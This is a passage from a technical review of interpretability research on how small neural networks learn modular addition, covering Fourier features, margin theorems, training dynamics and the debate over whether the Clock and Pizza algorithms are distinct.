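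Adam's dependence on axes also affects what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on addition modulo 47 with two copies of a transformer. The copies initially computed the same function, but the coordinates inside their attention heads were rotated relative to each other. Singh trained both on the same data in the same order. The copies differed only by rounding error with gradient descent, but separated at the first step with Adam. Singh compared the products of weights that determine where the heads attend, which are the same whatever coordinates the heads use. By the end of training with Adam, these products differed by 56 per cent. The copies could still have used the same general algorithm, since Singh didn't compare their Fourier frequencies.

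*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a much simpler setting. Even a small rotation of the data changed which linear classifier Adam found, and for almost all angles that classifier was further from the ideal boundary than the one gradient descent found.

Recent studies disagree on how much the residual stream's axes mean. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and concluded that their residual streams differ by an essentially random rotation. A dictionary of features learned from one copy failed on another, but after a single fitted rotation it worked almost as well as it had on the original.

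De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual coordinates across 12 language models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes matched better for every pair, and in a separate test on Pythia models the difference grew during training. The best rotation they found gave much better matches than the original axes.

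These findings are compatible. McCann's main measure is the distance between the fitted rotation and the identity, which leaves every axis in place. Shuffling 512 axes would give almost the same distance, so this measure can't rule out a weak tendency for individual axes to match. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some of this tendency comes from the hidden units. If a coordinate of the stream gets most of its input from a few units, that coordinate may respond to the same things they do, and the Adam optimizer may make this more likely.

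### What stays fixed

Nanda et al. and Nguyen used a version of Adam, so strictly speaking a rotation of the residual stream is not an allowed change for their networks. Their main findings would still hold after a rotation, because the strength of a frequency in the embedding is the length of a vector with 128 coordinates, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. But Nguyen also describes each coordinate of the embedding as a wave of one frequency, and a rotation would mix those waves. The architecture gives the coordinates no special role, so a pattern of one frequency per coordinate would have to come from training.

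For addition modulo a prime, five features stay the same under every allowed change of labels or coordinates: the number of key frequencies, the ratios between those frequencies, the gaps between the scores, the number of hidden units at each frequency, and the relation between those units' input and output phases. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This can be a fact about networks because it doesn't depend on the choice of labels.

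The number of dimensions that a group of units fills also stays the same when the tokens are relabelled or the units are reordered. *On the geometry and topology of representations* examined the inputs to hidden units that share a frequency. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in networks that add the two embeddings or pass them through attention, while networks that place the embeddings side by side needed four.

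A privileged description must survive every allowed change of labels and coordinates, but that isn't sufficient, because a full table of the network's answers survives them too. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both meet this requirement, since relabelling changes their frequencies but not their steps.

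## Does training favour the Fourier form?

Another way to rank descriptions is by whether gradient descent reliably produces the structure they describe. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and no attention, which are simple enough for proofs.

### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that let an untrained network add modulo p. Each hidden unit squares its input and uses one frequency k. With w = 2πk/p, its weight is cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number a, cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number b, and cos(wc + φ₃) for the candidate answer c. The phases must satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

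To see why this works, write A for wa + φ₁ and B for wb + φ₂. The unit computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Multiplying by the output weight splits these terms into more waves. One of them is ½cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃). The phase rule reduces it to ½cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at the right answer in every unit. The other waves keep a phase that varies from unit to unit, so they average out over many units with random phases.

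Gromov then trained networks modulo 97 and found nearly the same weights. Plain gradient descent without weight decay was enough. In the trained units, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The trained phases also cancelled the unwanted waves better than random ones do. This shows that training can find the Fourier solution, but not why it leads to that solution rather than others.

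### The largest margin

Training may favour the Fourier solution because it has the largest margin for weights of a given size. The margin on an input is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any input. Larger weights increase the margin without improving the method, so a fair comparison holds the size of the weights fixed.

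Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which networks have the largest possible margin. Their theorem assumes:

- one hidden layer of squaring units, with no constant terms
- all p² pairs in the training set, for a prime p above 2
- at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, which is 448 modulo 113
- a particular measure of size, the L₂,₃ norm, which takes the length of each unit's list of weights, adds up the cubes of these lengths and takes the cube root.

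Under these conditions, every unit with nonzero weights in a maximum-margin network has Gromov's form, with a single frequency, three waves of equal height, and phases that obey the sum rule. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit.

The proof starts with an easier quantity, the average margin, which compares the right answer with the average wrong answer over all inputs. Let u, v and r be a unit's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. Its contribution to the score of c is (u(a) + v(b))² · r(c), which contains u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). For a fixed a, the right answer runs once through every value as b varies, so the term u(a)² favours right and wrong answers equally. The same goes for v(b)². Only 2u(a)v(b) helps, and the Fourier transform turns its contribution into a sum of products:

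2/((p − 1)p²) · Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · r̂(−j), for j from 1 to p − 1

If the squared strengths must add up to 1, a sum of triple products is largest when all the strength is at one frequency. Equal shares for u, v and r at one frequency give (1/√3)³ ≈ 0.19, while dividing the strength equally between two frequencies gives 2 · (1/√6)³ ≈ 0.14.

The average margin cannot be smaller than the true margin, and the two are equal only if all wrong answers to a given input get the same score. Morwani and colleagues built a network that achieves this, so every maximum-margin network must too. For each input, its scores are therefore equal except for a higher one at the correct answer. A list of scores with this shape contains every frequency, and each unit supplies only one, so the network must have units for every frequency.

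The unusual norm matters because an ordinary sum of squares would favour a few large units. Doubling a unit's weights multiplies its scores by eight, but would multiply its term in a sum of squares by only four. The norm used here sums cubes, so the unit's term also grows eightfold.

An earlier theorem links margins to training. As the penalty on weight size shrinks towards zero, the margin of the weights that minimise the training objective approaches the maximum. Morwani and colleagues conclude that training does not reach solutions with lower margins, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimising weights. Their experiments modulo 71 support the conclusion for squaring units trained with the L₂,₃ penalty, where almost all the strength of each unit's input weights was at one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, the share was about 90 per cent.

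The theorem fits Nanda and colleagues' network less well. That network used five of the 56 frequencies, but it also had a trainable embedding and attention, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### How one frequency wins

He et al. tracked the weights during training instead of looking for the best final weights. Their proofs also assume squaring units and the full addition table, and cover early training from very small weights. Both inputs pass through the same weights, so a unit has one input phase φ and one output phase ψ, and the phase rule becomes ψ = 2φ.

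A unit with random weights starts with a little of every frequency. The competition then works as follows:

1. All scores are close to zero at first, so the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. In this state, reducing the loss is the same as increasing the average margin.
2. The average margin is a sum over units and over frequencies. Each frequency in each unit therefore develops independently of all the others.
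3. Let α be the height of the wave in the input weights, β its height in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ its misalignment. Then α grows at the rate 2pαβ · cos D and β at the rate pα² · cos D. Waves that are less than a quarter turn out of line grow, while the others shrink at first.
4. Meanwhile D moves towards zero at the rate p(4β + α²/β) · sin D. He and colleagues print a minus sign inside this bracket, but their equations for the two separate phases give a plus.
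5. Because α and β speed up each other's growth, a small lead becomes a large one.

The last step is easiest to see with two frequencies that are already aligned. If α = √2 · β, the equations give β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t), which becomes infinite in finite time. The table compares frequency A with a competing frequency B that starts 20 per cent smaller.

| Time, as a share of A's take-off time | Height of A | Height of B | Ratio |
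|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

The equations apply only while the scores are close to zero, so the real weights don't become infinite. If the starting weights are small enough, one frequency can dominate while the equations still apply.

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They proved that if all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. Alignment also comes early. In their equations, α²β · sin D stays constant, so a wave that starts with α = β and a quarter turn of misalignment is within 6 degrees of alignment by the time β reaches 1.8 times its starting value.

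### Many noisy units

A single unit is a poor guide to the answer. For inputs x and y, a squaring unit with aligned phases contributes to the score of candidate c in proportion to

cos²(w(x − y)/2) · [cos(w(x + y − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + c) + 4φ)]

The first wave in the brackets peaks at the right answer, and the other two depend on the unit's phase. He and colleagues found that the phases of units with the same frequency spread evenly around the circle, so these two waves cancel. This provides the analysis of phases that the 2023 study lacked, though for a simpler network.

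The factor in front does not cancel, so a unit is nearly useless when x and y lie almost opposite each other on its circle. Other frequencies place the same two numbers differently, so units with those frequencies can compensate. Frequencies compete separately within each unit, and in the experiment modulo 23 the 512 units covered all 11 frequencies.

The combined scores still include two false peaks. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the formula gives the right answer, 13, a score of 10.5 in suitable units. It gives 4.75 to both 6 (3 + 3) and 20 (10 + 10), and −1 to every other answer. The false peaks arise because a unit that uses the same phase for both inputs gives x + x the same phase as x + y. Gromov's separate input phases remove them.

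He and colleagues also built networks of 128 units with weights of fixed size. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. When they used all 11 but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the units varying in both frequency and phase.

### Waves or square waves

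The proofs use squaring units and most of the experiments use ReLU, but one test suggests that this difference matters little. He et al. trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |z|, z² or z⁴ but fell to about 4 per cent with z or z³. The network therefore relies on the even part of ReLU, ½|z|.

But ReLU does change the shape of the weights. In the same study, units that started at a single frequency k developed small components at multiples such as 3k and 5k. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found a much larger departure from a single frequency in networks with 256 ReLU units, trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 97. The input weights of most units were close to square waves, which jump between two levels. A square wave is a cosine plus smaller waves at odd multiples of its frequency,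 with 81 per cent of its strength in the main cosine. The 90 per cent that Morwani and colleagues measured with ReLU lies between that figure and the 100 per cent of a pure cosine.

The activation function seems to explain the shape of the input weights. Swaroop built networks by hand with either square-wave or cosine input weights. With 64 ReLU units, square waves gave 44 per cent accuracy and cosines 37 per cent. With 64 squaring units, square waves gave 80 per cent and cosines 96 per cent. In both the trained and the hand-built networks, each periodic unit had one main frequency, and its output phase was the sum of its input phases.

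Training therefore favours the frequency and phase pattern more consistently than it favours cosines. A two-level weight list can also be described as sorting the numbers into two groups by their position on the unit's circle, which is close to what McCracken and colleagues mean by an approximate coset.

### A unit that does not settle on one frequency

Gradient descent does not always favour a single frequency, even in the smallest possible network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves this for one ReLU unit trained without weight decay on the full addition table, modulo any prime from 5 upwards. One unit cannot learn to add, because it ranks the candidate answers in the same order whenever it is active. The proof therefore concerns only whether the unit's weights settle on one frequency.

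Memana chose starting weights for which only the pair (0, 0) activates the unit, and the unit's output lowers the score of the right answer, 0. Training reduces the error by weakening the unit's response to this pair until the unit outputs zero for every input. The gradient is then zero, so the weights stop changing. In each of the three weight lists, all entries but one are now equal. Each list is therefore a constant plus a multiple of a one-hot list. Apart from the constant, its strength is spread equally over all frequencies, so modulo 113 each frequency has 1/56 of the total.

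In another construction the unit stays active. It starts by raising the score of 0 for the pair (0, 0), and training keeps strengthening that response, so the unit memorises a single entry of the addition table. Its weights grow without limit, but their strength again approaches an equal spread over all frequencies.

Both outcomes persist when the starting weights change slightly, so each has a positive probability when the starting weights are random Gaussian. The unit can also go dead under ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps. The proofs don't cover Adam, training on small batches, or activation functions that are positive everywhere.

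Both constructions need starting weights at which exactly one pair activates the unit, and the probability of this is positive but extremely small. Modulo 113, one can choose 113 pairs, excluding the active one, so that no two have the same first number or the same second number. All 113 must be inactive, and each has an independent chance of one half. There are 12,769 choices of the active pair, so the total probability is below 12,769/2¹¹³, or about 10⁻³⁰. Other starting weights might fail too, but these constructions provide little evidence about typical ones.

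The counterexample is also consistent with the earlier theorems. Morwani's theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) units, and a squaring unit's output does not stay at zero over any range of inputs. The counterexample refutes the claim that gradient descent on modular addition is enough by itself to produce a single frequency.

### Features that change while the loss does not

The margin theorem describes the end of training and doesn't establish when the structure forms. Nanda and colleagues had already seen their key frequencies develop while the training loss barely changed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan studied this under stricter conditions in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026). They trained 20 networks, each with 512 ReLU units, on arithmetic modulo 31. Before starting these runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000.

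During that period, every network answered all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent. The loss could stay level because it also depends on confidence, which weight decay limits. The update rule, a relative of Muon, takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights could keep moving while the loss was flat.

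Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that the share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during training. Even a maximum-margin network scores only 0.4 on this measure, because squaring also produces terms in a − b, 2a and 2b. They also fitted new output weights to the hidden layer at regular intervals, using only the training pairs. The new weights reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs by update 6,500 in every run, at least 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. This suggests that the hidden layer contained a usable representation well before the network's own output weights could read it accurately.

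The Fourier fraction counts any function of a + b, including one that is 1 for a single sum and 0 for all others, so it doesn't test for waves. The result is good evidence that training builds up features suited to addition while the loss is level, but weaker evidence that the Fourier basis is the right one for describing them.

The paper also proves that the effect can occur in networks with one hidden layer. In one theorem, held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent while the loss stays within about 0.02 of its value for pure guessing. But the theorem starts from specially constructed weights and needs at least 515,302 hidden units for p = 101. Nobody has proved that ordinary random weights lead to such a state. In the experiments, the effect also depended on the update rule. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a normalised gradient instead in deeper networks, the loss kept falling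 while the networks learned to add.

The loss can also fall when there is no rule to learn. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that, early in training, networks reduce their loss faster on randomly labelled pairs than on correct ones. Examples that share an input and an answer reinforce each other. Random labels produce some examples like this, but the correct table has none, because each b gives a different answer for a fixed a. The training loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a network is acquiring Fourier structure.

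### A cause outside the analyst

He and colleagues write the weights as waves before they analyse training, so a critic could object that they chose the basis themselves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* avoids this objection by starting from the training data. For small weights and a smooth activation function, the leading part of the gradient depends on a set of tables, one for each first number x, that list how often each second number occurs with each answer. For addition, the table for x is a shift by x places, up to a constant factor. All the shifts have the Fourier waves as eigenvectors, as in Bamieh's proof, so each frequency develops separately in that basis. The derivation shows how the structure that Becker-Kahn found in the task enters the gradient.

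The method also gave a prediction for XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. XOR's tables share the Hadamard basis, which consists of lists of 1s and −1s. Networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 developed units that each concentrated on a single member of that basis. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise found that units settle on a single frequency in a generalised form of modular addition.

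The simplified equations can also predict which frequency will dominate an individual unit. In a test modulo 7 with 50 units, about half developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly in 93 per cent of those cases. Guessing among the three available frequencies would be right about a third of the time. Weight decay shrinks some units to zero because none of their frequencies grows soon enough.

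These successes are the best argument for using training as a criterion. A description that predicts the basis for a new task, or the frequency a unit will learn, depends on more than the analyst's taste. But researchers still choose the activation function, the norm and the update rule, and changing them changes what training produces. The approximation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also covers only part of training.

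Training can produce Fourier structure even in a network that doesn't add. Swaroop trained networks with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and they got only 0.4 per cent of the held-out sums right. When Swaroop kept only each unit's main frequency and phases and rebuilt the weights as ideal waves, the networks got 95.8 per cent right. Training had favoured the Fourier form in the original networks, so a description of them as adding by waves is natural by this criterion. But it is neither accurate nor faithful, because it would be wrong about nearly all their answers to held-out sums.

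The criterion also doesn't settle how a network combines its waves. The margin theorem fixes a unit's weights once its size, frequency and phases are given, but it doesn't determine how to describe the computation. McCracken and colleagues describe units as approximate cosets, while for similar units He and colleagues describe a majority vote that approximates a one-hot list. Zhong and colleagues had already noted the factor cos²(w(x − y)/2), which depends on the difference between the inputs, as a weakness of the Pizza. The Clock's formula has no such factor. Both the Pizza and the Clock use waves, so evidence that training produces waves is not enough to decide between them.

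## Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm or two?

The Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers on circles but combine two points on a circle differently. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues presented them as two algorithms that similar networks learn for the same task. Two papers from 2025, which share most of their authors, reply that all these networks follow one algorithm. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare different parts of the networks.

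### One sum by each method

As before, write w for 2πk/p, so that the number x sits at angle wx on the circle of frequency k. The Clock adds the two angles, which gives the point

(cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two embedded points instead:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. Each answer has its own line, and the region around it looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, so it depends on how far apart a and b are.

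To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Absolute values nearly do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos(2t). ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, whereas the Clock needs real multiplication. The two methods give candidate c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

To add 10 and 3 modulo 12 at frequency 1, both algorithms start with numbers spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The Clock adds these angles to get 390 degrees, or 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points, (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30. Zhong and colleagues write out a small version of the Pizza that uses four absolute values. It gives candidate 1 a score of 0.206, compared with 0.183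 for 0 and 0.174 for 2. The Clock gives candidate 1 a score of 1, and gives 0 and 2 a score of 0.866 each.

The Pizza's lead over the best wrong answer depends on the pair:

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: score of right answer | Clock: lead | Pizza: score of right answer | Pizza: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.768 | 0.085 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.206 | 0.023 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.134 | 0 | 0 |

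The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish the two sums, even though the first is 2 and the second is 4. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite.

Circles of other frequencies can compensate for this, and Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles with doubled angles. On such a circle, 10 and 4 are both at 240 degrees. The opposite point, at 60 degrees, is the position of the answer, 2, on the original circle.

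Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric sum of waves in a and waves in b contains the distance factor cos(w(a−b)/2). They therefore identify the Pizza by the pattern in its scores rather than by the exact circuit that produces them.

### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed attention at a constant in one, so that it could not use attention to multiply, and left attention trainable in the other. They then compared the transformers on two measures.

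Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the directions in which small changes to the embeddings of a and b would raise a given candidate's score fastest. The Pizza treats a and b alike, so the similarity should be close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the directions generally differ.

Distance irrelevance is how much the scores of correct answers vary among pairs with the same a − b, divided by how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means that the distance between a and b largely determines the score, as in the Pizza.

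| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in all the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. In the network with learned attention, accuracy on a single circle didn't depend on a − b.

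"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports results for many networks trained with different "attention rates" between 0 and 1, which set the mix of constant and learned attention. Networks with low rates mostly learned the Pizza and those with high rates the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher rate. Some networks near the boundary seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

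Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) or starting weights can lead to different algorithms. This is true near the boundary between the two algorithms, but moving the attention rate from 0 to 1 is a large change, since it determines whether attention can multiply at all. The diagram also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, had embeddings close enough to circles to count. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues didn't explain. McCracken and colleagues later traced these shapes to plots that combine waves of two different frequencies, so the shapes don't seem to need a third algorithm.

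### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues concluded in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the Clock and the Pizza are not distinct algorithms. Most of the evidence is in their longer paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*.

The researchers grouped the hidden units by frequency and studied each group as a whole, recording every unit's input to ReLU on all 3,481 pairs modulo 59. They included the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc.

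The reason is in the units' phases. Nearly every unit in the first hidden layer receives something close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ = ψ in every unit, this equals (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) · cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) · sin φ. Every unit then receives a mixture of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so together the units can represent only a disc.

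If φ and ψ are unrelated, the group needs all four of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These keep the two angles separate, so the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Networks that place the embeddings of a and b side by side learn this form. On a torus, pairs of opposite numbers are as far from other pairs as any pair is, so there is no weak spot at the centre.

The Clock's circle can't appear in either case, because its coordinate cos(w(a+b)) contains products of a wave in a with a wave in b, and the formula for the units has no products. The paper therefore concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

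To see how often the phases match, the researchers found the pair (a, b) that activates each unit most strongly. Matching phases put this pair on the diagonal a = b. They did this for 703 trained networks according to the main text, or 703 of each architecture according to the appendix. They then compared architectures by maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The appendix gives these distances, with the older measures alongside:

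| Architectures compared | Strongest pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
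| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two attention networks are the closest pair on every measure, which is good evidence that they resemble each other more than either resembles a network with side-by-side embeddings. But all the differences are statistically significant, and the paper's table labels the 0.775 for gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference", although the text beside it calls the distance small. The two measures that Zhong and colleagues proposed still distinguish the architectures, though not reliably for every network.

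A further test counted holes in the shapes that groups of units form. A disc has none, a circle has one loop and a torus has two. In networks with one to three layers, the first layer usually formed a disc in both attention architectures, and later layers formed a disc or a circle. The scores formed a ring with some thickness, because their strength still depended on a − b.

### Whether the Clock has disappeared

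The case against the Clock depends on where the multiplication is supposed to happen. *On the geometry and topology of representations* takes the Clock to mean that the attention layer has already produced the point at angle a + b. But in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the products at three of the five key frequencies had to come from the ReLU units. A network can have a disc after attention and still turn it into waves in a + b one step later.

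The same point resolves an apparent conflict about individual units. Nanda and colleagues fitted the units' outputs after ReLU and needed product terms, while the 2025 papers fitted the inputs to ReLU and needed only separate waves in a and b. Both fits can be right, because ReLU creates products. Similarly, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say in the workshop abstract that both architectures contain Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and in the scores. This is milder than concluding that the Clock does not occur.

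Attention also does some multiplying. According to an appendix to the longer paper, some first-layer units in models with learned attention receive a product wave as well as the two separate ones. The appendix describes attention as a weak nonlinearity.

A small product term could matter more than its share of the variance suggests. When a and b are 29 steps apart on a circle of 59 points, they are almost opposite, so the two separate waves nearly cancel. Their sum has a height of only 0.05, compared with 2 when a = b. A product wave that made up 1 per cent of the total variance would have a height of 0.14, so it would dominate for the pairs on which the Pizza does badly. Even 0.15 per cent would be enough to match the sum. Finding 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions therefore doesn't rule out a useful Clock-like contribution, which might explain why the learned-attention network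 did well on opposite numbers on a single circle. Nobody has yet tested this by removing the product terms.

Outside these architectures, attention can do most of the multiplication that the Clock requires. In the image generator that Kim and colleagues studied, one factor of each product came from the attention weights and the other from the vectors that those weights combine.

### Approximate cosets

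McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are a single algorithm at a higher level. They start with what one unit responds to, which is an approximate coset. This is a run of neighbours when the numbers are arranged in the order they appear on the unit's circle.

Their main example compares frequency 11 for the moduli 66 and 67. Modulo 66, the wave cos(2π · 11a/66) equals cos(2πa/6), so it depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. The wave equals 1 at all 11 multiples of 6, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, no two numbers share a position on the circle, but numbers that differ by 6 are still neighbours because 11 × 6 = 66 is one less than 67.

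| a | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave modulo 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wave modulo 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.930 | 0.892 | 0.513 | −0.999 |

McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer units whose weights are waves activate only on approximate cosets. The proof is short because any wave is positive on a run of neighbours. They acknowledge that the result depends on a broad definition of "approximate coset" and on the assumption that units are periodic, so most of the paper tests whether units in trained networks are periodic.

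The claim still has content. Each wave in the table is positive for 33 numbers. There are about 10¹⁹ sets of 33 numbers from 0 to 66, but only 2,211 of them form a run of neighbours on the circle of some frequency. But a unit whose positive values form such a run probably has a single main frequency, so the evidence for approximate cosets is largely the same as the evidence for waves.

McCracken and colleagues replaced the units with fitted waves and checked whether the network could still add, using many learning rates, amounts of weight decay and random seeds. In networks without attention, separate waves in a and b were enough in every layer over much of that range, even with four hidden layers. In networks with attention, they were enough in the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

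### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders, as in the earlier example modulo 6. In the approximate version, each frequency gives higher scores to the candidates near the right answer on its circle. Different wrong answers are near the right one on different circles, so only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. Modulo 66, for example, a network could use frequencies 33, 22 and 6, whose waves give the remainders after division by 2, 3 and 11. Networks did favour frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that gave no exact cosets. The researchers saw no important difference between units with exact cosets and units without them, so they widened the definition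 to cover both.

They then estimated how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m frequencies chosen at random with equal weight, the right answer should beat every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. Modulo 113, ln n is about 4.7, so five frequencies should give an even chance of a lead above 0.78. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The derivation relies on approximations, and the paper calls the result a heuristic, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with ln n for moduli up to several thousand.

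The derivation also assumes the Clock's scores, which are sums of plain waves in a + b − c, without the Pizza's distance factor. A Pizza network with the same frequencies would have a smaller lead on some pairs, but the formula doesn't give the size of the difference.

Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learn about n/2 frequencies, as the maximum-margin theorem would suggest, rather than a number logarithmic in n. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, but they say they don't know why. The logarithmic bound only gives a number of frequencies that should be enough, so a network can learn more without contradicting it, and the bound doesn't explain which networks will.

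### How the level of analysis changes the count

McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used "algorithm" for what a network does at one frequency, while they use it for the strategy of the whole network. With the findings side by side, the count changes from row to row:

| Part of the network | Finding | Number of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first-layer units | Mostly one wave in a plus one wave in b; some products with learned attention | One, with exceptions |
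| All units of one frequency | A disc in three architectures and a torus in the fourth | Two, but both attention networks have the disc |
| Scores of right answers | Different amounts of dependence on a − b | Two ends of a range |
| Whole network | Several frequencies jointly pick out the answer | One |

*On the geometry and topology of representations* treats the disc and the torus as one shape because the disc is a projection of the torus. The paper suggests that networks may always learn a universal shape or a linear projection of it. But a projection can lose almost any information, and even a single point is a projection of a torus. The information lost here matters, because pairs of nearly opposite inputs all land in almost the same place on the disc but not on the torus.

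A higher-level description unifies several cases if it predicts something about all of them. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem does this by predicting logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies across architectures. But it drops details that affect behaviour, such as which pairs a network is likely to get wrong. Merge sort and quicksort are both divide-and-conquer algorithms, yet programmers count them as two because they can take very different amounts of time on the same list. The Clock and the Pizza can count as one algorithm for someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network will use, but not for someone who wants to know where it will make mistakes.

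In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. Zhong and colleagues' claim is about the steps, which belong to the algorithmic level. On that reading, the two papers disagree less, because networks that share a computational account can still follow different steps. But McCracken's account probably belongs somewhere between the two levels. It describes more than the task, since a lookup table also adds correctly without using any frequencies.

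Later papers have used the unified account without settling whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two. Nguyen credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all known algorithms for modular addition, but in the same literature review cites the Pizza as evidence that several algorithms exist. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* reports the unification only as a claim by McCracken and colleagues.

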